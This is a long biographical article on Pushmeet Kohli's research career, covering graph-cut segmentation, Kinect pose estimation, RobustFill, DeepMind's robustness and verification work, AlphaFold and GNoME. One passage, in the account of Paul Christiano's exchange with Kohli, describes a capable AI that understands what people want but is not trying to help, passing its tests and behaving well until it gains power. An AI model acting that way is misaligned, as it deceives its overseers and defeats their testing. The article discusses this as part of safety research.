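# Pushmeet Kohli: from Microsoft Research to leading science at Google DeepMind

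## Computer vision and program synthesis at Microsoft Research, 2007–2017

Pushmeet Kohli is a computer scientist who leads Google DeepMind's Science and Strategic Initiatives unit and, according to his Google Research staff profile, is also Chief Scientist of Google Cloud. His career bears on two debates about AI, one over whether engineers can show that a system they trained does what they intended, and the other over how far such systems can speed up science. He came to both after about ten years at Microsoft Research, where he worked mostly on computer vision and, towards the end, on software that writes programs.

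### From Warangal to Redmond and Cambridge

Kohli grew up in Dehradun, in northern India, and studied computer science at the National Institute of Technology, Warangal. A course there interested him in formal methods, which use mathematics to prove what a program will and will not do. He described what happened next in a podcast episode, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). Microsoft had just opened a research lab in India and was asking computer science departments to nominate students for internships. Kohli's department nominated him without telling him. After an interview held in the middle of the night in India, he went to Redmond, near Seattle, to work with the company's formal methods group. He had not planned to leave India or do a doctorate, but the researchers in Redmond persuaded him to do one, and a Microsoft researcher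 who was leaving to become a professor offered him a place he had not applied for.

That professor was almost certainly Philip Torr, his doctoral adviser. Torr spent six years at Microsoft Research before taking a chair at Oxford Brookes University, according to the Royal Society's *Professor Philip Torr FREng FRS*. The title page of Kohli's thesis, *Minimizing Dynamic and Higher Order Energy Functions using Graph Cuts* (Kohli, 2007), gives his university as Oxford Brookes and the date as November 2007. Some profiles of Kohli instead name the University of Oxford, a different institution in the same city, but Torr did not return there until 2013.

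Kohli then held a postdoctoral post at Trinity Hall, Cambridge, and joined the Machine Learning and Perception group at Microsoft's Cambridge lab, whose vision side Torr had founded. He was also an associate of the university's Psychometric Centre, according to CSaP's *Dr Pushmeet Kohli*, a Cambridge University profile. He also worked in Microsoft's Seattle and Bangalore labs, served as technical adviser to Rick Rashid, the company's Chief Research Officer, and ended as director of research for the Cognition group, according to Caltech's *Pushmeet Kohli*, a conference biography. Caltech and Google both put his time at Microsoft at ten years. Analytics India Magazine's *Pushmeet Kohli On Solving Intelligence at DeepMind for Humanity & Science* gives eleven, but ten fits better with his thesis of late 2007 and his move to DeepMind in 2017.

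### Labelling an image by cutting a graph

The thesis deals with a routine task in computer vision, giving every pixel in an image a label such as "object" or "background". The standard approach assigns each possible labelling a number, called its energy, and looks for the labelling with the lowest energy. In the simplest case the energy has two parts. The first adds a number for each pixel, which is low if the pixel's colour suits its label. The second adds a penalty for each pair of neighbouring pixels with different labels, because objects are mostly solid and a lone "object" pixel surrounded by background is probably a mistake.

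In a two-pixel example of the effect, labeling pixel A as background carries a penalty of 1, and labeling it as object carries a penalty of 4. For pixel B, the penalties are 3 for background and 2 for object. Giving the two pixels different labels adds a penalty of 2.

| Pixel A | Pixel B | Label costs | Penalty | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| background | background | 1 + 3 | 0 | 4 |
| background | object | 1 + 2 | 2 | 5 |
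| object | background | 4 + 3 | 2 | 9 |
| object | object | 4 + 2 | 0 | 6 |

Without the penalty, each pixel takes the label with the lower score, so A becomes background and B becomes object, for a total of 3. The penalty raises that total to 5, while labelling both pixels background gives only 4. B is therefore labelled background to match A, even though its colour weakly suggested "object".

Listing every labelling is practical for two pixels but not for an image, since the number of labellings doubles with each pixel added. Graph cuts avoid this problem by building a network with one node per pixel and two extra nodes, a source and a sink. The links are weighted so that each way of cutting the source off from the sink corresponds to one labelling, and the total weight of the cut links equals that labelling's energy. In the example, the links from the source to A and B have weights 1 and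 3, the links from A and B to the sink have weights 4 and 2, and a link of weight 2 runs each way between the pixels. The minimum cut removes both source links, with a total weight of 4. Pixels cut off from the source are labelled background, as both are here. Fast algorithms for finding a minimum cut already existed. They compute the largest possible flow from source to sink, which equals the total weight of the minimum cut.

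The construction needs links with non-negative weights, and this restricts the energies it can handle. For two labels, 0 and 1, and costs that involve at most two pixels at a time, the minimum cut gives the exact answer when every pairwise cost E satisfies

E(0,1) + E(1,0) ≥ E(0,0) + E(1,1).

This is the submodularity condition, which requires the total energy of the two ways neighbours can disagree to be at least that of the two ways they can agree. In the example, 2 + 2 ≥ 0 + 0. An energy function that assigns lower values when neighbours differ violates the condition. Minimizing functions of that general kind is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient method that works for all of them.

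The "dynamic" part of the thesis concerns sequences of similar problems, such as the frames of a video. Kohli's algorithm keeps the flow it found for one frame and adjusts the network to fit the next. Where the old flow exceeds a link's new capacity, the algorithm adds constants to a few links to make the flow valid again without changing which cut is smallest. Earlier researchers had done this for changes in the values assigned to single pixels, and Kohli extended it to arbitrary changes, including changes in the penalties between neighbouring pixels. When a user corrected a segmentation by hand, solving the problem afresh took 120 milliseconds. Reusing the flow reduced this to 45, and also reusing the algorithm's search trees reduced it to 25, with identical results. The gain shrinks as more of the network changes.

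"Higher order" means that a single cost can cover a whole group of pixels, for instance one that favours giving an entire patch of similar colour the same label. Common methods slowed down exponentially as groups grew, but Kohli identified families of group costs that graph cuts could handle with thousands of pixels in a group. With many labels the overall problem remains NP-hard, so his method makes a series of moves, each the best available, and may not reach the best possible labelling. He continued this work after joining Microsoft. *Exact Inference in Multi-label CRFs with Higher Order Cliques*, which Ramalingam, Kohli and colleagues wrote with Torr's group, described special classes of many-label problems that can be solved exactly.

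An energy function is a specification, a statement of what a system should do, written in this case as a formula. Finding its exact minimum doesn't help if the formula describes the wrong thing. In an example from his thesis, Kohli segmented a picture of a person using only colours and edges. The algorithm correctly found the lowest-energy labelling, but the result was, in his words, "nowhere close to the ground truth". He fixed this by adding a simple stick-figure model of the human body to the energy, so that labellings shaped like a person had lower energy.

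### Kinect

The best-known project he joined at Microsoft also involved human bodies. In the summer of 2008, the Xbox team asked the Cambridge lab for help with a secret device, later sold as Kinect, that would let people control games by moving. Kohli and Shotton (2016) recount in *Key Developments in Human Pose Estimation for Kinect* that the team already had a prototype that followed a player from frame to frame, but the player had to start in a set pose and the software soon lost track. Xbox wanted a method that worked from a single frame and used only a fraction of the console's computing power.

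The researchers turned the problem into pixel labelling. Kinect's camera records the distance to each point rather than its colour, and their software assigned every pixel in this depth image to one of 31 body parts, then clustered the labelled pixels to locate the joints. To label the pixels, they used a decision forest, a set of branching tests, each comparing the depths of a few nearby pixels, that ends in a probability for each body part. They did not use graph cuts because random fields, the family of models behind the energies in Kohli's thesis, were too slow, and depth gave such a strong signal that penalties between neighbouring pixels proved unnecessary.

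A decision forest is a machine learning model, a program whose behaviour comes from a training procedure that fits it to examples, so nobody wrote those tests by hand. The examples were a million synthetic image pairs, each matching a depth image of a computer-generated person with the correct body-part labels. In *Efficient Human Pose Estimation from Single Depth Images*, Shotton, Girshick and colleagues describe how the team recorded actors dancing, kicking and driving, then transferred the poses to 15 virtual characters with varied builds, hair and clothing.

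No recording could cover every pose a player might strike, so the project depended on generalization, meaning how well a model handles inputs that were not in its training data. The forest had an advantage because it used only the neighbourhood of each pixel, and a new pose of the whole body is often a new combination of familiar arm and leg positions. The researchers found that recordings of each limb moving separately through a wide range were enough in practice. Kohli later told Wiblin that Kinect was the first time he thought "very deeply" about models of this kind.

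Kohli can fairly be called a contributor to the research around Kinect's body tracking, but not its inventor. *Real-Time Human Pose Recognition in Parts from a Single Depth Image*, by Shotton, Fitzgibbon and colleagues, introduced the body-part method that made the product possible, and Kohli was not a co-author. He was third author of the 2011 follow-up by Girshick, Shotton and colleagues, *Efficient Regression of General-Activity Human Poses from Depth Images*, which dropped the body-part labels and let each pixel vote directly for the positions of the joints, including joints out of the camera's view. He also co-wrote a 2012 extension that took account of a player's height or torso direction, and the longer journal paper that combined the body-part and voting methods.

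Kohli is also seventh of ten authors on two papers titled *KinectFusion*, which used the same camera to map rooms instead of people. Izadi, Newcombe and colleagues (2011) showed a user carrying a Kinect around a room and building a three-dimensional model of it within seconds. In the fuller paper, Newcombe, Izadi and colleagues (2011) explain that the software merges every depth reading into one growing surface and locates the camera by matching each new frame against that whole surface, because matching it only to the previous frame lets small errors accumulate. The paper later won a ten-year impact award.

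Outside computer vision, Kohli worked on psychometrics, the measurement of psychological traits, and on game theory. *Pushmeet Kohli*, a Microsoft Research index of blog posts, connects his game theory work with Project Waterloo, a Facebook game for studying strategic behaviour.

### RobustFill and programs learned from examples

By 2019 Kohli was describing the history of software as a shift from telling a computer how to do something to telling it what to do, often by showing it examples. But examples are only "a partial specification", he told Wiblin, so a model may fit all of them and still not do what was intended.

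In his last months at Microsoft, Kohli helped build RobustFill, a system for program synthesis, the automatic production of a computer program from a specification. Its task came from FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel. A user with a column of text types the desired result for a few rows, and the software fills in the rest. Given "January" → "jan" and "February" → "feb", it should work out the program "take the first three characters and put them in lower case" and turn "April" into "apr".

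*RobustFill* (Devlin, Uesato and colleagues, 2017) used a neural network for this job. This kind of machine learning model consists of layers of simple arithmetic units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. The network reads the examples character by character and writes a program one symbol at a time, in a small language designed for editing text. A separate copy of the network handles each example, and the system pools the copies' results before choosing each symbol, so that each choice takes all the examples into account. Only a few hundred real tasks were available, far too few for training, so the researchers generated random programs and random text for them to work on, then ran the programs to get the outputs. The network trained on 256 million such programs in about a day.

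The system keeps up to 1,000 candidate programs, runs them on the user's examples and discards any that give a wrong result. This matters because when the network could offer only one program, that program reproduced the examples only about half the time. A program that passes may still fail on the remaining rows, so the researchers tested the system on rows it had not seen. For each of 205 tasks from real spreadsheets, they showed it four examples and counted a success only if all six remaining rows were exactly right.

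RobustFill succeeded on 92% of the tasks, against 34% for the best earlier neural system, which Kohli had also co-written. Some of that gap came from a richer programming language, because about a fifth of the tasks needed a function that the new language added. Excel's hand-built FlashFill also scored 92%, though its engineers had developed it on those same tasks. When the researchers put typos into the examples, RobustFill still scored 80%, while FlashFill, which looks for exact matches, fell to 6%. But the typos were artificial, and RobustFill had trained on random errors of the same kind, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it would handle real users' mistakes.

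Devlin and colleagues also tried a network that wrote the answers directly instead of writing a program. In a like-for-like comparison, it got every row right on 53% of tasks, against 81% for the version that wrote programs. It was more often partly right, which might suit a tool that suggests one cell at a time. But without a program to run against the examples, it couldn't catch its own errors before showing them to the user.

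That check covers only the rows the user has filled in. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) says that RobustFill tolerates typos but that purely neural synthesis does not guarantee correctness. The paper's own method does guarantee it, assuming the correct label is always among those its neural components propose.

RobustFill could only write programs that rearranged text, unlike the systems that now write general-purpose software. But AlphaCode and AlphaEvolve, both from teams Kohli later led at DeepMind, used the same routine on a far larger scale, proposing many programs, running them and keeping the ones that worked. Kohli moved to DeepMind in 2017, the year RobustFill came out, and his first job there was to find out whether neural networks could be trusted on untested inputs.

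## Testing and verifying neural networks at DeepMind, from 2017

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, was famous by 2017 for AlphaGo, a program that had beaten top players of the board game Go. In his 2019 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Kohli explained why he took up robustness there, but not why he left Microsoft. Robustness is a model's ability to keep behaving correctly when its inputs are unusual or chosen to make it fail. Kohli found that DeepMind's research was on a different scale from work elsewhere, and soon decided it was extremely important to stress-test such powerful methods before anyone relied on them. He said DeepMind's founders agreed. Studying robustness took him back towards formal methods, the subject of his student internship.

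Kohli called his group the safe and robust AI team. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, a 2019 blog post by Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, gave its name as Robust and Verified Deep Learning and listed seven members, including Jonathan Uesato, who had worked on RobustFill. Another member, Chongli Qin, said in a talk that the team's job was to make sure every algorithm DeepMind deployed went through certain specification checks. DeepMind also had a technical AGI safety team, which studied problems that might come with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to take on practically any task. Kohli called it a sister team and said that the two shared techniques, but that his own team worked on problems that were already happening. By then he was also running DeepMind's science programme.

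The blog post defines a bug as any behaviour that does not match the specification. Its example is an image classifier that correctly labelled a photograph of a sloth with more than 99% confidence. The researchers then altered the picture, changing no pixel by more than 0.0078 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier labelled it a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. They usually test a model on examples held back from training, but this measures average performance and can miss such failures.

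### Searching for rare failures

Random testing is a slow way to find rare failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that it takes at least 100 million miles of driving to show with reasonable confidence that a car crashes less than once in 100 million miles. They wanted to use a second neural network to predict the most dangerous situations and test those first. But that network needs failures to learn from, and a well-trained system rarely fails. Their simulated humanoid, trained over 300,000 attempts at standing, fell only about once in 110,000 attempts.

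The researchers collected failures from earlier versions of the same system. A half-trained humanoid falls often, and they assumed that similar situations would topple the finished one. Their predictor estimates the probability of failure from the starting situation and the stage of training. To test the finished system, the program draws a batch of random starting situations, runs the system from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the system fails.

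They tried this on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car, where hitting a wall counted as failure. These are the median results from five trained systems of each kind.

| | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in runs | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
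| Time, guided search | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |

Training the predictor took 5 minutes for the car and 70 minutes for the humanoid. Including that time reduces the overall speedup to 27 times for the car and 61 times for the humanoid. Needing fewer runs matters more for a physical robot or car, where each run is expensive.

The same predictor can help estimate how often a system fails. The program tests risky situations more often than they would occur by chance, then gives failures in them less weight to compensate. If it tests a situation ten times as often as chance would, each failure there counts as a tenth. This method needed 15,000 runs to estimate the humanoid's true failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000. In another trial, Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. Random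 testing found no failures in 36 of them, so its results could not show which was safest.

The method depends on the finished system failing in ways similar to its earlier versions. If it fails in new ways, the predictor will misdirect the search, and the estimated failure rate may be too low. Both trials also took place in simulators, where failures could be detected immediately. Kohli is the last of nine authors on this paper and on the team's main paper about training. The last author is usually the senior researcher, so both papers are better evidence of his team's work than of his own.

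A related DeepMind project searched for mazes in which a navigation system would fail. The system matched human players on average, but Kohli and colleagues report that it never found the goal in some surprisingly simple mazes that nobody had designed to deceive it. Kohli told Wiblin that either "nature" or an adversary will find a bug, and that the system's owner bears the consequences in both cases.

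### Training a network on its worst case

Even a strong search for failures can miss one. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten 8 that a network still classified correctly after ten 200-step attempts with a standard attack. An exhaustive search then found a change to the image, within the same size limit, that made the network classify it as a 2.

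The alternative is to calculate what a network could do across a whole range of inputs. Kohli described this to Wiblin as asking an "infinite number of questions at the same time", and compared it to a room, which holds infinitely many points inside six flat surfaces. Interval bound propagation, the simplest version, replaces each input with its lowest and highest possible values, then works out the lowest and highest values each layer can output.

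Take a unit that computes 2·x1 − x2, where x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3. The output is smallest when x1 is low and x2 is high, which gives 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. It is largest when x1 is high and x2 is low, which gives 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. So the output must lie in [0.5, 1.1], and if the specification says it must be positive, this proves it for every input in the range. For a whole layer with weights W and constants b, the method tracks the midpoint μ and half-width r of each range:

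new μ = Wμ + b, new r = |W|r.

Here the midpoint is 2·0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the half-width is 2·0.1 + 1·0.1 = 0.3, which gives the same range.

The bounds can also be much too wide, because the method does not track how values are related. Suppose one layer copies x, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, into two units, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as if they could vary separately, so it gives bounds of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the specification requires the output to stay below 0.1, the network meets it, but these bounds cannot prove that. Errors like this build up from layer to layer.

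Gowal and colleagues tightened the bounds by subtracting a rival label's score from the correct label's score before bounding the result. Suppose the correct label scores 3h and a rival scores 2h, with h between 0.4 and 0.6. Bounded separately, the scores lie in [1.2, 1.8] and [0.8, 1.2], so a tie looks possible. Subtracting first gives h, which is at least 0.4, so the correct label always wins.

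Their main idea was to train the network so that the simple bounds would work on it. They used the training objective

loss = κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (worst-case loss).

The worst-case loss gives the correct label its lowest possible score and every other label its highest. Training starts with κ at 1 and no allowed change to the image, then slowly lowers κ to 1/2 and widens the allowed change, because starting with the final values made training unstable. The bounds are very loose at first and tighten as the network adapts to them. The result surprised the field because earlier work had suggested that good guarantees needed more elaborate bounds. The method was also fast, taking 3.5 seconds for one pass through the training data on a small network, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for a leading rival method.

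The results are verified error rates, meaning the share of test images for which a solver could not prove that the network gives the right label under every allowed change. The new method cut the best previous rate from 19.32% to 8.05% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, when each pixel could change by 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it cut the rate from 78.22% to 67.96% for changes of up to 8/255. The researchers also trained a network on shrunken photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and proved it correct for about 6% of the images under changes of at most 1/255. That network mislabelled 84% of unaltered images, compared with 49% for an ordinary network.

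These guarantees concern tiny changes to particular test images, and Uesato and colleagues noted that many researchers doubted their practical value. As an example of another kind of specification, Qin described training a classifier to detect smiles while a second model generated versions of each face with a different skin tone. The gap in accuracy between two groups of different skin tone fell from 33% to 3.8%. This improvement came from showing the classifier hard cases, though, and the method gave no guarantee.

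### Formal verification and its reach by 2026

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification for every input in a defined set. Training needs bounds that a computer can recalculate millions of times, but a proof about a finished network can use a slower calculation that gives tighter bounds. Kohli and colleagues described a method that looks for the largest possible violation of the specification. Finding it exactly is too hard, so the method solves an easier "dual" problem, any solution of which gives an upper limit on the largest violation. If that limit is below zero, no violation exists. Kohli's thesis relied on the same principle, since the size of any flow through a graph sets a minimum on the weight of every cut.

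The team called this method "sound but incomplete", meaning that everything it proves is true but it can't prove every true statement. Complete methods can in principle settle every question, but at worst they check possibilities one by one. A later talk abstract from Los Alamos National Laboratory, on joint work with the DeepMind team, reported proofs about networks that had not been possible before, but described making verification both tight and scalable as a remaining challenge.

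Interval bounds are still part of the best training methods. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) combines them with adversarial examples and guidance from a second network. The table gives the share of test images each group could prove its network classifies correctly.

| Images | Largest change per pixel | Gowal and colleagues, 2018 | Melis and colleagues, 2026 |
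|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 97.8% | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 50.0% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 32.0% | 35.8% |

A specially designed type of network reaches 40.4% on the last row. Even so, eight years of work have brought only modest gains on the harder CIFAR-10 test, whose images are 32 pixels across. Networks trained only on adversarial examples resist attacks well in practice, but they remain almost impossible to verify. When Melis and colleagues gave a leading tool 1,000 seconds to verify such networks, it failed on all of the first ten images.

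Verification tools are now tested on larger networks than the DeepMind team's. The yearly competition for these tools included a network with 138 million parameters, its adjustable numbers, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). But the competition's benchmark for vision transformers, relatives of the networks behind chatbots, used models with only about 70,000 parameters, and its sentence classifier had about 4,000. The organisers still call neural network verification an open problem. They also warn that many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers, so borderline cases can give a different result when the network runs.

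A tool called vibecheck came second of 13 tools in the competition. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding system. This is relevant to the hope, expressed in the 2019 blog post, that AI would help verification keep up with AI.

The kind of verification Kohli's team worked on has not yet scaled to large language models, which have billions of parameters. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the main formal tools still apply only to small networks, and that most defences for language models, including training on human feedback, have no provable guarantee. It predicts, however, that proving individual properties of models with billions of parameters will become feasible. Among papers that address the problem directly, *BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier for language models, *Conic Certification of Transformer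 Attention* (2026) deals with one of their central components, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explores an approach based on formal language theory.

### Is safety a separate subject?

Kohli told Wiblin and Harris that he does not see safety work as a tax on developing AI, though many people do. He compared it to wearing a seat belt on a drive around the world. The belt hardly matters over one kilometre, but it makes the driver much more likely to finish the whole journey. If the chance of a serious crash were one in 100,000 per kilometre, a 40,000-kilometre trip would carry a risk of about one in three. On this view, reliability is part of making a system work. He acknowledged that the right amount of caution depends on the setting, and that a quick experiment needs less than a safety-critical product.

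He also thought that near-term and long-term safety problems were basically alike, since both concern whether a system does what people want. He granted one important difference in how the systems are specified. A system with a narrow job needs only a narrow specification language, but nobody knows what language would be adequate for a system that can attempt anything.

Kohli argued more broadly that specifying what we want is harder than verifying it. "You can only verify what you can specify," he said. Engineers can write a rule about pixels as a formula, but they have no formula for "car" that includes every car and excludes a child's four-wheeled scooter. He was fairly optimistic about verification itself, pointing out that although nobody can write a program that decides whether every possible program will stop, engineers have good tools for checking many real ones. The record since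 then suggests that he underrated the difficulty of verification at scale. His point about specification still stands, because *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* also reports that researchers lack an adequate mathematical description of wording changes that preserve meaning.

A few weeks later Wiblin asked Paul Christiano about these views. Christiano, then at OpenAI, researched AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (Bensinger, 2019) reproduces the exchange. Christiano, who had only skimmed the transcript, agreed that making AI do what people want and making it more capable are closely linked, and thought it more likely than not that people would find a good solution. But he was less optimistic than Kohli sounded, and put the chance of a mistake that loses most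 of the future's value in the tens of per cent.

He welcomed the team's methods. Ordinary training does nothing to rule out catastrophic failures in new situations, and he thought this mattered in both the short and long run, though he found it hard to say in which it mattered more. Adversarial testing helps but will miss some failures, and he saw verification as a partial answer to that. He also wanted work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network.

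His first disagreement was about what counts as progress. He distinguished work that changes the direction of AI from work that only changes when things become possible. If all AI research sped up equally, he argued, the same problems would arrive sooner, with no better chance of being solved. He thought this would matter little in the long term, though faster progress might well benefit people over the next century. Bensinger, who posted the exchange, disagreed with both men and would consider a general speed-up bad.

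Christiano also disagreed about which failures matter most. A system that misunderstands its instructions is a poor product, so companies have a strong reason to fix it. He worried more about a very capable system that understands what people want but isn't trying to help them get it. Such a system could pass its tests and sell well.

The seat-belt argument is weakest for a system that behaves well until it has real power. The argument works when failures show up early and cost the developer money, and such a system might give no early warning. Kohli's point about specification makes this worry harder to dismiss, because nobody can yet write "is trying to help" as a property for a verifier to check. But Christiano did not show that such systems would arise, and his argument does not rule out the failures Kohli's team was studying.

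Kohli's and Christiano's views lead to different advice about jobs. Kohli held that every machine learning practitioner should be asking whether their system generalizes, so someone who cannot get a job in safety can still do useful work elsewhere. He suggested learning by trying to break models, for instance by drawing a 4 that any person would recognise but a classifier would not. Christiano thought people could have a large impact by being "fussy" about which problems they work on, and should favour those that companies would not need to solve anyway. He considered a job improving an average product roughly neutral for the long term. He said it could still be a sensible way to build skills before moving into alignment, but agreed with Wiblin that people tend to stay where they are and persuade themselves that the work is useful. Both men would have recommended a job in adversarial testing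 or verification.

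## Choosing scientific problems for AI: AlphaFold and new materials

In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026), an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, Kohli explained why he had joined DeepMind. He had enjoyed the technical puzzles of computing but wanted to understand the world more deeply. By chance he met Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, who saw AI as a way to find out how nature works. After AlphaGo, Hassabis believed AI was ready for the hardest problems in science, and he encouraged Kohli to set up and lead the AI for Science programme. Kohli wrote the essay when science had become his main job, so it may give science more weight than it had in 2017, when he started by working on robustness.

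### Four conditions

Kohli looks for what he calls "root node" problems, scientific bottlenecks whose solution would make many later discoveries possible. In an interview with the newsletter Decoding Bio, published by Lubroth (2026), in *The Three Forms of Scientific Intelligence*, he gave four conditions for taking one on:

1. Experts agree that solving the problem would be transformative.
2. They agree that somebody will solve it eventually.
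3. They nearly all agree that this will not happen in the next five to ten years.
4. Kohli's team thinks the experts are right on the first two points and wrong on the third, and that it can solve the problem in a half or a third of the time they expect.

If experts expect a problem to take ten years, then, the team must believe it can finish in three to five. Under this rule, experts in each field decide which problems matter, and the team judges only how soon it can solve them. An AI lab may well have an advantage in judging that, because it knows how fast its own methods are improving.

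Kohli told Lubroth that the unit has started work on roughly two problems a year for eight or nine years, or 16 to 18 in all. It takes on so few because defining a problem and deciding how to measure progress take a lot of work. Kohli treats measurement as essential, though it is not one of the four conditions. He had argued similarly in his robustness work that engineers can only verify what they can specify. He did not say how many of the 16 to 18 met their target, so outsiders cannot work out how often the rule leads to good choices.

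### AlphaFold

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. Each is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and the shape the chain folds into largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but finding the shape in a laboratory can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Predicting the shape by computer had been a "grand challenge" of biology for fifty years.

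Kohli gives three reasons why the problem suited AI. First, a protein has far too many possible shapes to try one by one. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10^47 shapes. Second, success was easy to measure, because a predicted shape could be checked against the one found in the laboratory. Third, biologists had spent decades collecting solved structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which gave a network plenty of examples to learn from.

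They had also built a fair test. Every two years, the organisers of CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, give competitors the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The main score, from 0 to 100, is the average of the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of the right position. A prediction with 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its amino acids within those distances would score 70. The organisers informally treat a score of about 90 as comparable with laboratory work.

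DeepMind's first AlphaFold came top in 2018, with a median score of 58.9 on the hardest proteins. Kohli admits that it was not accurate enough to be useful to scientists. A team led by John Jumper then redesigned the system, and in 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 87.0 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 overall. The new version compares a protein's sequence with those of its relatives in other species. If two positions tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, and the network combines many of these clues to work out where each atom goes.

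AlphaFold clearly meets the first condition, but the third is harder to check because Kohli cites no forecasts that biologists made before the project began. He also published the four conditions long after AlphaFold had succeeded, so AlphaFold is an example of the rule rather than an independent test of it.

The AlphaFold database now holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly every catalogued protein. According to Kohli, more than three million researchers in 190 countries have used it to study subjects from malaria to enzymes that break down plastic. His own team used AlphaFold to build AlphaMissense, which predicts whether changing a single amino acid is likely to cause disease. This is the kind of follow-on work expected from solving a root node problem, although the number of users does not measure how many discoveries depended on the database. Kohli says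 that how proteins move and what they do are still open questions.

Kohli led the programme, but he credits Jumper with leading the redesign and describes him as co-leader of the AlphaFold project. Jumper and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who won his share for designing new proteins. Jumper announced on 19 June 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic after nearly nine years at DeepMind, as Reuters reported in *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (Singh, 2026).

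### GNoME and the 800 years

Kohli's second main example is Graph Networks for Materials Exploration, or GNoME, a system that searches for new crystals. Batteries, solar panels and computer chips depend on inorganic crystals, and finding a new one by trial and error can take months.

GNoME predicts whether a crystal is stable, meaning that it could not lower its energy by breaking up into other substances. Suppose elements A and B form a known compound, AB, whose energy is 0.40 units per atom below that of the pure elements. A candidate crystal, A3B, could break up into pure A and AB, with half its atoms in each, and the average energy would then be 0.20 units below. If the energy of A3B is 0.25 units below, breaking up would raise it, so the crystal counts as stable.

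Each discovery also raises the standard for the others. Suppose a second candidate, A7B, has an energy 0.11 below that of the pure elements. It is stable compared with a mixture of A and AB, which averages 0.10 below. But once A3B is on the list, A7B could break up into A and A3B, which average 0.125 below, so it no longer counts as stable. This is why GNoME found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with everything known before, but only about 381,000 that were still stable when also compared with one another.

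*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how the search worked. The researchers began with a network trained on about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project, a public database. The network treats a crystal as a graph, with atoms as nodes and links between nearby atoms, and predicts the crystal's energy. The researchers generated more than a billion candidates, mostly by replacing some or all of the atoms of one element in a known crystal with those of another. They used the network to pick out promising candidates, then checked these with density functional theory, a slower physics calculation. They added the results to the training data and repeated the process six times. The share of the network's picks that passed the physics check rose from under 6% to more than 80%. For a second version, which started from the chemical formula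 alone, it rose from under 3% to 33%.

Most of this evidence comes from calculation. When the researchers rechecked their simpler crystals with a more accurate form of the theory, 84% were still stable, compared with 90% for the Materials Project. They also found that 736 of their crystals matched structures other scientists had made in laboratories. That is good evidence that the method can find real crystals, but only 184 of these were new since the project began.

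Kohli writes that releasing the stable candidates delivered the equivalent of "eight hundred years' worth of scientific progress that day". Merchant and Cubuk (2023) first gave the figure, as "nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge", in Google DeepMind's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*. They do not show the calculation, but they say that earlier computer searches had found 28,000 stable materials in about a decade, or 2,800 a year. Dividing 2.2 million by 2,800 gives 786 years, which is probably the source of the figure. Other reasonable ways of calculating it give very different results.

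| Crystals counted | Rate of earlier discovery | Equivalent in years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 million | 2,800 a year, over the previous decade | 786 |
| 381,000 | 2,800 a year, over the previous decade | 136 |
| 381,000 | about 6,000 a year, 2021 to 2023 | 64 |

The last rate comes from Merchant and colleagues, who found that the number of stable crystals known from other sources grew from 35,000 to 48,000 between 2021 and 2023. Kohli makes the claim about the stable candidates, so 64 or 136 years would be a fairer figure than 800. All three figures are based on counts of predicted crystals, which are a narrow measure of scientific progress.

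### What chemists made of the list

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two experimental chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. More than 18,000 of the 384,870 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities. Another 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium, which are highly radioactive. Together, these entries make up about 11% of the list.

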